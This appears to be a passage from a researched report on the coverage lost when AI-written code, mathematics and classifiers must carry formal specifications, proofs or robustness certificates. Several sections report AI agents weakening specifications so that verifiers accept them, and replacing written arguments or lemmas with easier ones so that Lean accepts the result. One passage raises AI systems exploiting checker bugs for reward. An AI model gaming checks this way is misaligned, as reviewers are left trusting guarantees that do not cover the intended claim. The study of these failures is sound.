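Half of the successful attempts therefore came with a specification that failed the audit. Together, the two results mean that 36% to 47% of the problems, depending on the verifier, ended with both a patch that passed the tests and a specification that passed the audit. If a reviewer blocked every patch with an unfaithful specification, the coverage loss would be 45% to 58% of the problems the baseline solved, whereas counting only accepted proofs would show almost no loss.

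The baseline's score of 85.0% is too high, however, because the hidden tests miss many faults. To find these, an AI auditor wrote new tests for the 425 baseline patches that had passed. A new test counted against a patch only if the maintainers' fix passed it and the patch failed. The auditor found faults in about 134 of the patches (31.5%), which lowered the baseline's score to 58.2% of the 500 problems.

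According to an appendix of *SWE-Proof*, this audit has not been run yet, although the main results include it. The finding is still plausible, because a similar audit refuted about 30% of the passing patches that Claude had written with requirements in structured English. Some of the faults may be differences that users wouldn't mind, though the auditors were supposed to discard any test of behaviour that the task didn't require.

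If the baseline really solved only 58.2% of the problems, blocking unfaithful specifications would eliminate between a fifth and two fifths of its correct work. This estimate assumes that every patch with a faithful specification is correct.

When patches were written from a correct formal specification that had been supplied, requiring a proof provided the missing assurance and lowered the average score by only 0.9 points. With correct requirements in structured English, Claude passed the tests on 97.8% of the problems, but the search for faults reduced this to 80.0%. These results are not fully comparable, because the researchers did not search the proved programs for faults in the same way.

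### Larger changes and changes that no specification could express

The repairs in SWE-bench Verified are small, typically a few lines in one file. *SWE-Proof* also used 242 problems from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes or adds nine functions and 146 lines. On these problems, requiring Claude to supply its own specification and a proof did lower the score, from the baseline's 61.2% to between 47.9% and 50.0%, a net loss of about a fifth of the problems the baseline solved.

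Nearly all of this loss came from the work on the specification. When the researchers asked for a specification and proof but graded only the patch, the score was still 49% to 51%. Even supplying the agent with a correct specification didn't help, and the patches written from one scored 55.8% to 59.9%. The researchers suggest that a specification of the central behaviour draws the agent's attention away from the rest of a large change. The judges passed 31% to 49% of the specifications Claude wrote for these problems.

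The researchers started with all 266 Python problems in SWE-bench Pro, but for 22 of them (8%), no precondition or postcondition could express the change.

| Kind of change | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming or moving code | 16 | Six commands in a web browser get a new prefix |
| Changing how other code calls a function | 2 | A function loses one of its parameters |
| Changing an internal data structure | 2 | A list becomes a read-only list with the same contents |
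| Changing an effect outside the computed values | 2 | A process stops accepting an input channel |

In these 22 problems, the tests depend on something other than the values a function receives and computes, such as a command's name. Both the old code and the new code would satisfy a specification that covered only those values, so a proof would give no evidence that the agent had made the change.

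The scores above leave out these problems, so they understate how much coverage is lost under a rule that accepts only this kind of specification. Other checks could cover some of these problems. For instance, a simple program can confirm that an agent has moved a function without altering it by comparing the text before and after.

### Specifications for contest problems

Programming contest problems are much more precise than most bug reports, with exact limits on the input and a definite right answer. Models still had difficulty writing specifications for them in spring 2026. Xie and colleagues also asked their ten models to write the Verus specifications for VeriContest. In another task, each model had to produce the specification, the program and the proof together. The table gives the results for the four models with the best programming scores.

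| Model | Correct program | Correct specification | All three parts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.8% | 17.3% | 3.5% |

A generated precondition had to allow exactly the same inputs as the benchmark's precondition. To test a postcondition, the researchers usually turned it into a program that had to accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. Human experts compared the specifications that these methods couldn't check.

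GPT-5.5 could write correct programs for 981 problems but completed the whole task for only 68, a coverage loss of at least 93%. The models had only one attempt and saw no error messages from the verifier. Finding the proofs is no longer the obstacle on this benchmark, but even with perfect proofs, the specifications GPT-5.5 wrote would have limited it to at most 57% of the problems.

More than half of that remaining loss would probably be easy to recover, because 72% of GPT-5.5's incorrect specifications contained syntax errors, which the verifier reports immediately. About 83% of its specifications with valid syntax were correct, compared with only about 42% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Error messages would help Claude less, because they don't show what a specification with valid syntax leaves out.

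The two models' answers to one problem show that a checker can accept an answer with a worse specification and reject one with a better specification. The task, mentioned earlier, was to find the first and last position of a number in a sorted list. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct program and proved that its result always contains two numbers. Verus accepted this, although the specification doesn't define which numbers they should be. GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification but couldn't complete the proof, so Verus rejected its answer. A rule that counts only acceptances would reward Claude for writing a specification that requires less of its program.

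### Verified programs with almost no specification

Sometimes the specification doesn't constrain the answer. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, and Dafny verifies the program and translates it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to make ten attempts at each of the 164 short problems in the HumanEval benchmark. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs (99.1%).

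Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had a postcondition, and 1.9% had one that named a predicate or function from the accompanying specification. A predicate is a named condition, such as "m is the largest element of the list". On two harder benchmarks, Dafny accepted 97.2% and 92.2% of the programs, and 2.7% and 2.3% of the accepted ones had a postcondition of the second kind.

Without a postcondition, Dafny still checks that the program finishes and never reads outside a list, but it doesn't check that the answer is right. Most of the programs worked, and 92.6% of the attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests, but the evidence for their correctness came from those tests, and the proofs added little to it.

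The prompt probably explains much of this result. It contained an example with no postcondition, only sample inputs and expected outputs. Dafny assumes during verification that the program produces these outputs, and checks them only when the program runs. The experiment therefore shows that a 99.1% acceptance rate can mean little when nobody examines the specifications, but not how good a specification Claude would write if asked for a complete one.

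Vempaty and colleagues also warn that looking for a named predicate checks only form. A postcondition such as `r == 2 * x` may state everything the user wanted without naming a predicate, so the remaining 98% of the programs are not all empty of meaning. A named predicate may also be true of every output, and so pass the test but guarantee nothing. The researchers tested only one model and did not separate the effect of its ability from that of the prompt.

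#### Failures despite a stated requirement

In a second experiment, the researchers used their own system, which rejects any program part whose postcondition doesn't name a predicate or function from the specification. The system translates verified Dafny programs into Rust. A program counted as fully verified only if every part passed.

| Problems | Attempts | Fully verified programs | Failed hidden tests |
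|---|---|---|---|
| 208 simple problems | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.5%) |
| 687 VeriContest problems | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.8%) |

Weak specifications are one likely cause of these failures, but the researchers did not establish the cause of each one. The translation into Rust might have introduced a fault, or the tests might have been wrong.

Checking the specifications directly gives stronger evidence about them. The researchers used the method of Xie and colleagues to check the specifications of the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of the specifications (41%) passed. The other 781 programs gave the right answers on the tests and had accepted proofs, but their specifications did not match what the problem required.

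### When the description itself is incomplete

While building VeriContest, Xie and colleagues corrected 132 of its 1,006 specifications, or 13%. AI agents had drafted most of the specifications and human experts had reviewed them, but running the postconditions on wrong outputs still exposed 60 that were too weak.

One of the faulty specifications was for a problem about making burgers from a given number of tomato and cheese slices. The program must return two numbers, the large and small burgers that use up all the slices, or an empty list if no combination does. The specification allowed two numbers only if a solution existed but didn't require them when one did, so a program could return an empty list even when there was a solution. The experts corrected it by replacing "only if" with "if and only if".

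Some descriptions don't contain enough information for anyone to write the right specification. For example, someone reported that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, could return a list of probability thresholds whose first value was above 1, and suggested capping the values at 1. The maintainers instead set the first value to infinity to show that it wasn't a real threshold, and the hidden tests require infinity.

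A specification that followed the report exactly would accept the capped values, which fail the tests, and reject the maintainers' solution. *SWE-Proof* found similar gaps between the report and the tested behaviour in 11 to 37 of the 500 problems, depending on the verifier. Even a better specification writer would have to ask the maintainers what they wanted, because reading the report more carefully would not reveal it.

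## How much mathematics is lost when every proof must be checked by machine?

In mathematics, the formal statement of a theorem is the specification and a formal proof is the certificate. By autumn 2026, AI agents could turn a long research proof into a formal one within days. A rule that accepted only formal proofs would have delayed many of that autumn's results, but there is little sign that it would have blocked them permanently. The greater loss would have been in the other things mathematicians produce, such as explanations and conjectures.

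### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Some papers came with proofs in Lean, and others only with ordinary mathematical text. Since the same model found all the results, the release gives a rough idea of how much would remain if only the formal proofs counted.

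The published counts differ, partly because some people counted papers and others counted problems. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported 162 verified manuscripts two days after the release. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, which is about 156 if they meant 42% of the 372 problems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, counted 290 theorems with Lean code in November. For around 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

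| Date | What was counted | Number | Share of 722 papers | Share of 372 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Verified in Lean | 162 | 22% | 44% |
| 10 October | Complete Lean certificate | about 156 | 22% | 42% |
| 12 November | Some Lean code | 290 | 40% | 78% |
| 12 November | Lean code that states the main theorem | about 252 | 35% | 68% |

The November post also gives the share of papers with some Lean code as around 45%, which would be 325 papers, not 290. There are almost two papers per problem, so several papers can share one theorem, and 325 papers could correspond to 290 theorems. Alternatively, the 45% may be an October figure for the 372 problems, which would give 167, close to the other October counts. It is unclear from the post which explanation is right.

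If each of the 290 theorems belongs to a different problem, about 120 of the 372 problems still had no Lean statement of their main result in mid-November, a coverage loss of 32%. This figure assumes the other 252 pass every check. Xena saw no reason to expect failures but noted that nobody had yet run all the checks on many of them.

Even so, 32% is a poor estimate of what Lean can't handle. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised further formalizations as the company obtained them, so a missing file may only mean the work was unfinished. The November post also suggests that OpenAI published while some formalizations were incomplete. Two months earlier, when OpenAI announced only ten results, all ten had Lean proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* confirms that their main files contained no missing proofs or additional axioms.

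One of the incomplete cases is a paper with a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A strict rule would have let through the corollary but not the claimed proof of the conjecture, so it would reduce the quality of the mathematics that gets through as well as the amount.

The rule would also have prevented some errors in the release. OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had a Lean proof, because of a sign error. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 that needed repairs, which they regard as normal for research mathematics. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI cautioned that results without formal proofs might contain errors. Some of the 120 problems may therefore not be losses.

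### From a written proof to an accepted one

A written proof leaves out steps that a trained reader can supply, and a formal proof has to contain them all. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes how to do this conversion with AI agents. Armstrong, a mathematician in Paris, and several collaborators had formalized seven research papers or theorems in two to three weeks. The procedure has five steps:

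1. If there are several published proofs, an agent compares them, picks the one that looks easiest to formalize and writes an outline.
2. An orchestrating agent draws up a dependency graph, a map of the statements in the proof that shows which ones follow from which.
3. The agents write the main theorem and the most important lemmas in Lean and then freeze them. From then on no agent can make its own task easier by weakening one of these statements.
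4. Up to a dozen agents prove the statements. Most of the work goes to a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, which gets about 80% of it right. More capable models clean up the rest.
5. Lean compiles the whole project and its kernel checks the proofs.

Armstrong uses ordinary subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT at $200 a month, several of each. Formalizing a 145-page paper took about 36 hours.

#### Missing definitions

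Some theorems are easy to state in Lean because its main library, Mathlib, already has the definitions. In one of OpenAI's October results, the model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The function's zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The paper is 199 pages long, but the Lean statement takes nine lines, so an expert can easily confirm that it expresses the theorem correctly.

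At the other extreme, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. If an AI system proved that statement, someone would still have to check that those lines express the conjecture correctly before accepting the proof.

Even a short statement can be wrong. Xena gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

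`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

A faulty Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement, since a statement doesn't have to be true to compile, but nobody can prove it. Trying to prove a theorem therefore exposes a mistake that makes it false, but not one that makes it too weak, because then the proof succeeds and the result is, in the words of noze, "true and off target".

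The classification of finite simple groups shows how hard such a check can get. Groups are mathematical descriptions of symmetry, and the theorem lists all the finite ones that can't be broken down into smaller ones. The company Axiom announced a formal proof in autumn 2026. The file that states the classification depends on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, which don't fit into any of the theorem's infinite families. The November post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those definitions carefully.

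The post argues that the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the definitions had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and unprovable. But this reasoning only covers omissions. A definition so broad that it admitted groups that don't belong on the list would make the theorem easier to prove.

#### Citations, length and compilation

A written paper can use any published theorem by citing it. If that theorem isn't in Mathlib, a formal proof has to include a proof of it and of whatever it depends on. For example, OpenAI's October paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new papers from the same release. A complete formal proof would have to cover all three.

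Formal proofs are therefore very long.

| Formalization (2026) | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million |
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on fluid flow | 414,000 |
| Armstrong and Vicol's 145-page paper | 270,000 |
| Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol's paper on fluid flow | 87,000 |

Most people can't compile the largest machine-checked proofs at home. Anthropic, which produced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, asked the November post's author to look at it, but the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

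### What the formal proof adds to the cost

Few projects allow a direct comparison, because benchmarks for formal proof seldom record what the same system can solve in ordinary text. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, comes closest. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, and OpenAI's agents proved that it can.

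According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked at once, and the proof was ready 88 hours after the first one started. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours, or 19% more time. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra for this stage, although a considerably stronger internal model had found the proof, so formalizing the proof didn't require as much ability as finding it.

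The 19% measures time, not money. The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on the problem, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for the Lean stage. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison estimated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried that week would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million, which is consistent with the executives' figure.

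Formalizing the proof of an ordinary result may well cost more than finding it. The average result in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Armstrong's formalizations mostly took 36 to 48 hours with up to a dozen agents. The two figures measure different things, and OpenAI may have faster methods, but a gap of this size would explain why OpenAI, with hundreds of new results, published many before the Lean versions were ready.

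Until recently, formalizing a proof took far longer. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a 2005 estimate that a person needs 40 hours to formalize one page of an undergraduate textbook. Cook supposes that a page of a research paper takes 20 times as long. The 166 pages of OpenAI's paper would then need 166 × 20 × 40 = 132,800 hours, nearly 8,000 times the 17 hours that OpenAI reported. This somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because it compares one person's working hours with the elapsed time of a system that can run many agents at once. The factor of 20 is also a guess. But even a large error from either source would leave an enormous reduction in time.

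### The Riemann hypothesis exists mainly in Lean

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude as a Lean library, without an accompanying paper. A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

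The statement was the easy part because Mathlib already had one that experts had vetted. It says that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Comparator (described earlier) and a second, independent tool confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement.

The proof itself was much larger. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 modules, which together export to a 61.6-gigabyte file. One independently written checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes to check it on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads and needed about 50 gigabytes of memory. Any university department could therefore check even one of the longest formal proofs ever written.

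At first, some checkers could neither accept nor reject the proof. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, didn't support a type of definition that the proof uses. A third, lean4lean, reached its time limit on five modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. In this case, incomplete checkers held up correct work, and the fix took hours.

#### The bug in Lean's kernel

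In 2026, a soundness bug was found in Lean's kernel, and Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published a post-mortem in August. This bug was deeper than the one Trail of Bits used for its false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because that one was outside the kernel. Xena mentions people who concluded that little can be learned from Lean verification, since there may be more bugs and AI systems will exploit whatever earns them a reward. The Xena post takes the middle position that Lean code provides real information, but only after somebody has run the right tests on it.

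People ran those tests for the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's own kernel and several checkers written by different people in different programming languages accepted the exported proof. The checkers con-leche and con-ron also come with formal proofs, relative to standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The checks ran on an inert export, so malicious code in the library couldn't interfere. Lean now also lists the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that benchmarks independent checkers.

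None of these precautions excludes any mathematics. They add some computing time and can be repeated on old proofs whenever somebody finds a new bug.

### What the Navier–Stokes dispute is about

Critics have raised two objections to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, one about the problem stated in the Lean theorem and the other about the written paper. Neither objection is that the theorem is false.

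#### The right theorem about the wrong fluid

The official description of the prize problem lists four statements, labelled A to D, and proving any one of them settles it. Statement C allows an external force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's agents proved both C and D. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking of a fluid with no external force. The agents' force is smooth, as the rules require, but so contrived that nothing like it would occur in nature.

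Later in September, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol proved that this kind of breakdown can't happen once the force is removed. Armstrong and collaborators formalized that proof too. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett that the prize problem is settled but the main problem about the equations is not.

The Lean theorem is faithful to the official text, but that text, written in 2000, doesn't match the question most specialists wanted answered. A checker can't detect this kind of mismatch. Demanding a formal proof didn't cause it, since the same agents would have reached the same result with an ordinary proof, but Lean's acceptance of the proof may make the mismatch easier to overlook.

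#### A paper that its Lean proof doesn't cover

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compare the written paper with the Lean code and find that the two give different arguments. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but argue that we cannot infer from this whether the written proof is correct. They take no position on whether it is.

They illustrate this with the school-level claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, although p(0) is 1. They asked the model to write that argument in Lean, but it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the new proof, but the original was still wrong.

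An AI system that only has to produce a proof Lean accepts can always replace the written argument with a different one. It keeps revising until its proof passes, and when the written argument has a gap, switching to a different argument is often the easiest way to get there.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, one of their examples is Lemma 8.6. It concerns an equation Nφ = F, in which N takes the derivative in a fixed direction v, and it bounds the derivatives of the solution φ by those of F. The written proof goes as follows:

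1. Write F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k made up of two whole numbers. Solving the equation amounts to dividing the size of each wave by v·k.
2. The number v·k can be close to zero, but for this direction it is never smaller than a constant divided by 1 + |k|. So the division makes each wave larger by a factor of at most about 1 + |k|.
3. If F has four more derivatives than φ needs, its waves shrink by a factor of (1 + |k|)⁴. Together with step 2, that leaves (1 + |k|)⁻³.
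4. Because k has two components, the sum of these terms over all frequencies is finite for any power beyond 2. The power here is 3, so the bound holds.

The Lean proof assumes five more derivatives instead of four, which leaves (1 + |k|)⁻⁴. The sum then converges faster, but the lemma is weaker because it requires an extra derivative. This makes no difference to the final theorem, where F has derivatives of every order. A mathematician who wanted to use the four-derivative version elsewhere would have only the written proof to rely on.

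The other example is an estimate of how pressure acts near the edge of a large region. The written bound depends on one measure of the flow, while the Lean bound also depends on a second. The written proof cites a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform, whereas the Lean proof uses a simpler case that is easy to prove from scratch. My guess is that the agents were avoiding a gap in the library, though Bastounis and colleagues don't say so.

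Armstrong's practice of freezing the important lemmas as well as the main theorem would reduce such differences, because the Lean proof must then go through the same stages as the paper. It wouldn't remove them, because somebody still has to judge whether each frozen lemma means the same as the paper's version, and Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can do this reliably for every text.

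### What a checked theorem leaves out

Under a strict rule, OpenAI could have released the Lean files but not the 722 papers, because no checker can confirm that a written explanation is right. Mathematicians would then lack explanations in cases like the Riemann hypothesis. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge's proof would run to about 60,000 pages in ordinary language. Alpöge expects most of it to be unnecessary.

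Mathematicians began at once to work out why the proof succeeds. By 22 November, Michael Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which he describes as a work in progress. It derives the hypothesis from thirteen assumptions and proves none of them outright. On 2 December, two weeks after Lean had accepted a complete proof, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a much shorter derivation. It builds on a simplification by Sernau but still leaves one necessary bound unproved.

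Rubinstein wrote the guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. A rule that let AI systems deliver only checked proofs would have forbidden that help, even though the theorem was already certain and a mistake in the guide could do little harm.

Mathematicians value explanations partly because they learn by doubting them. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) gives the example of a straight line and a circle, which meet in at most two points. Anyone who tries to picture a third point soon sees why there can't be one. The essay accepts theorems that Lean has verified, but compares believing them to trusting an authority, since a certificate gives the reader nothing to argue with.

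Conjectures would also be lost, because by definition nobody has proved them yet. A weaker rule, requiring only that the formal statement compile, would allow conjectures, but it would also allow the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem and countless true statements of no interest. Deciding whether a conjecture is worth working on takes judgement.

Torres (2026) reports in *No. 025* that 25 winners of the Fields Medal signed a declaration in September describing AI companies' focus on benchmarks as "severely misaligned" with the goals of mathematics. Torres also quotes Holtz, who observes that Lean can't settle who deserves credit for a result, which was in dispute after the Navier–Stokes announcement. These complaints about the choice of problems and about credit apply to AI-written mathematics with or without formal proofs, so the rule doesn't cause them. Mathematicians would lose AI-written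 explanations and conjectures under the rule, unless it makes an exception for text that people will read as unverified.

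## How much accuracy do neural networks lose when each prediction needs a guarantee?

Nobody knows how to write a specification for "this photograph shows a cat", so an image classifier can't supply a proof that its answer is right. Researchers instead certify a weaker property, that no small change to the image would alter the answer. Many networks lack this property. Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that changes too small for a person to see can alter these networks' predictions.

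Even the weaker guarantee lowers accuracy substantially. Ordinary networks correctly classify over 99% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set. When each answer also needs a certificate, the best recent accuracy figures range from 82% down to about 40%, depending on how large a change to the image the certificate has to cover.

### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

A prediction has *certified robustness* within a given radius if there is a proof that every input within that distance gets the same prediction. Researchers mostly measure distance in one of two ways:

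- **Largest change.** Every colour value in the image may change by up to the radius. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 allows each one to move by eight levels.
- **Total distance.** This is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A radius of 1 lets a single value go from nothing to full brightness. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet photograph, it allows each to move by less than one level.

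Three figures then describe a classifier. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images it gets right. *Accuracy under known attacks* is the share it still gets right after attack programs have searched for a harmful change within the radius. *Certified accuracy* is the share it gets right and for which a verifier has proved that no such change exists. The true share of robust, correct answers lies between the last two figures, because attacks can miss harmful changes and the verifier can fail to prove that a robust answer is robust. A network that is very hard to fool may therefore have a certified accuracy of zero.

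### Interval bounds on two neurons

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network with a range. For example, a small network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons. The first neuron computes x₁ + x₂, the second computes x₁ − x₂, and both replace negative results with zero. The final score is the first neuron's output minus the second's, and a positive score means "cat". The table shows the calculation for the input (3, 1) at two radii, where the radius is the most that x₁ and x₂ can each change.

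| Quantity | Value | Range for radius 0.4 | Range for radius 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 2.6 to 3.4 | 2.4 to 3.6 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| First neuron | 4 | 3.2 to 4.8 | 2.8 to 5.2 |
| Second neuron | 2 | 1.2 to 2.8 | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| Score | 2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | −0.4 to 4.4 |

The lowest possible score is the first neuron's minimum minus the second neuron's maximum. For radius 0.4 this is 3.2 − 2.8 = 0.4, so the answer is certainly "cat". For radius 0.6 it is −0.4, so the method can't certify the answer.

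But the prediction is also safe at a radius of 0.6. The first neuron reaches its minimum when x₁ is low, and the second reaches its maximum when x₁ is high, so both can't happen at once. The score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which stays between 0.8 and 3.2. Interval bounds certify this input for any radius below 0.5, although the true limit is 1.

Each operation in interval arithmetic takes at most four times as much computation as its ordinary counterpart, according to *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025). Better verifiers carry formulas through the layers instead of ranges, and would find the 2x₂ in this example. They can also split the problem into two cases when a neuron might or might not be set to zero, and check each. The number of cases can double with every such neuron. Exact verification of this common type of network is NP-complete, so the time probably grows exponentially in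 the worst case.

### Votes over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. It uses only the network's outputs.

Suppose the network answers "cat" for a share p of all possible noisy copies. If somebody alters the image, this share can change only gradually. To express the limit, we need the inverse normal distribution function Φ⁻¹, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5 and about 2.33 for 0.99. When the image moves by a total distance r, Φ⁻¹(p) falls by at most r/σ. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as Φ⁻¹(p) stays above 0, so the certified radius is

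R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16. The formula treats all the other classes as one class. It simplifies the formula that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proposed in 2019, which gives a larger radius when several classes share the remaining votes.

Nobody can run the network on every possible noisy copy, so p must be estimated from a sample. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) both use an initial 100 copies and another 10,000 to estimate p, and accept a 0.1% chance of error. The formula then uses a cautious lower estimate of p instead of the observed share. Establishing that p is at least 0.99 requires the network to label about 9,930 of the 10,000 copies "cat". If the lower estimate is below 0.5, the classifier gives no answer.

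The guarantee is therefore statistical, and the certificate may be wrong for up to one image in a thousand. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower estimate is only 0.9993, so with σ = 0.5 the radius can't exceed 1.6.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) started with a classifier that labels 88.6% of ImageNet images correctly and used an image generator to remove much of the noise before classifying. Even so, the method with the best clean accuracy got 70%, 60% and 48% right at the three noise levels tested. The classifier is the same in each case, so the comparison isolates the accuracy lost to smoothing fairly well.

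### Clean and certified accuracy side by side

A third approach builds the limit into the network. In a *1-Lipschitz* network, the scores never change by more than the input does, measured by Euclidean distance, so the gap between two scores can shrink by at most √2 times the size of the input change. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same image. In an ordinary network, the winning class leads by 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 erases that lead. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the lead is 0.34, which guarantees that the prediction stays the same for any change smaller than 0.34/√2 ≈ 0.24.

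The results below come from four works. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes six image classifiers trained using interval bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares such networks with SortNet, an earlier 1-Lipschitz design. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales 1-Lipschitz networks up to two billion parameters. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) presents HyCAS, which relies on smoothing noise.

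| Test set and permitted change | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value by 2/255 | Interval-trained | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, each value by 8/255 | Interval-trained | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, each value by 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-10, total distance 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, total distance 0.75 | HyCAS | 85.4% | 44.3% |
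| ImageNet, total distance 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, total distance 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, total distance 1.5 | HyCAS | 72.3% | 32.7% |

HyCAS's clean accuracy may have been measured at a lower noise level than its certified accuracy, and HyCAS has only been shown to beat the methods in its own comparison. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that smoothing with an image generator gives the best certified accuracy on ImageNet, so the ImageNet rows probably understate what smoothing can do.

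Certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. The same LipNeXt network has a certified accuracy of 81.7% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255, and 55.8% at 108/255.

*VanillaBench* (2026) reports that ordinary reference networks reach a clean accuracy of 99.44% on CIFAR-10 and 93.58% on ImageNet. With these as the unrestricted baseline, the coverage loss on CIFAR-10 is at least 18% for a total distance of 36/255, 34% for changes of 2/255 and 59% for changes of 8/255. For LipNeXt on ImageNet at 36/255, it is at least 56%. These figures mix the effect of the certificate with differences in network size and training data.

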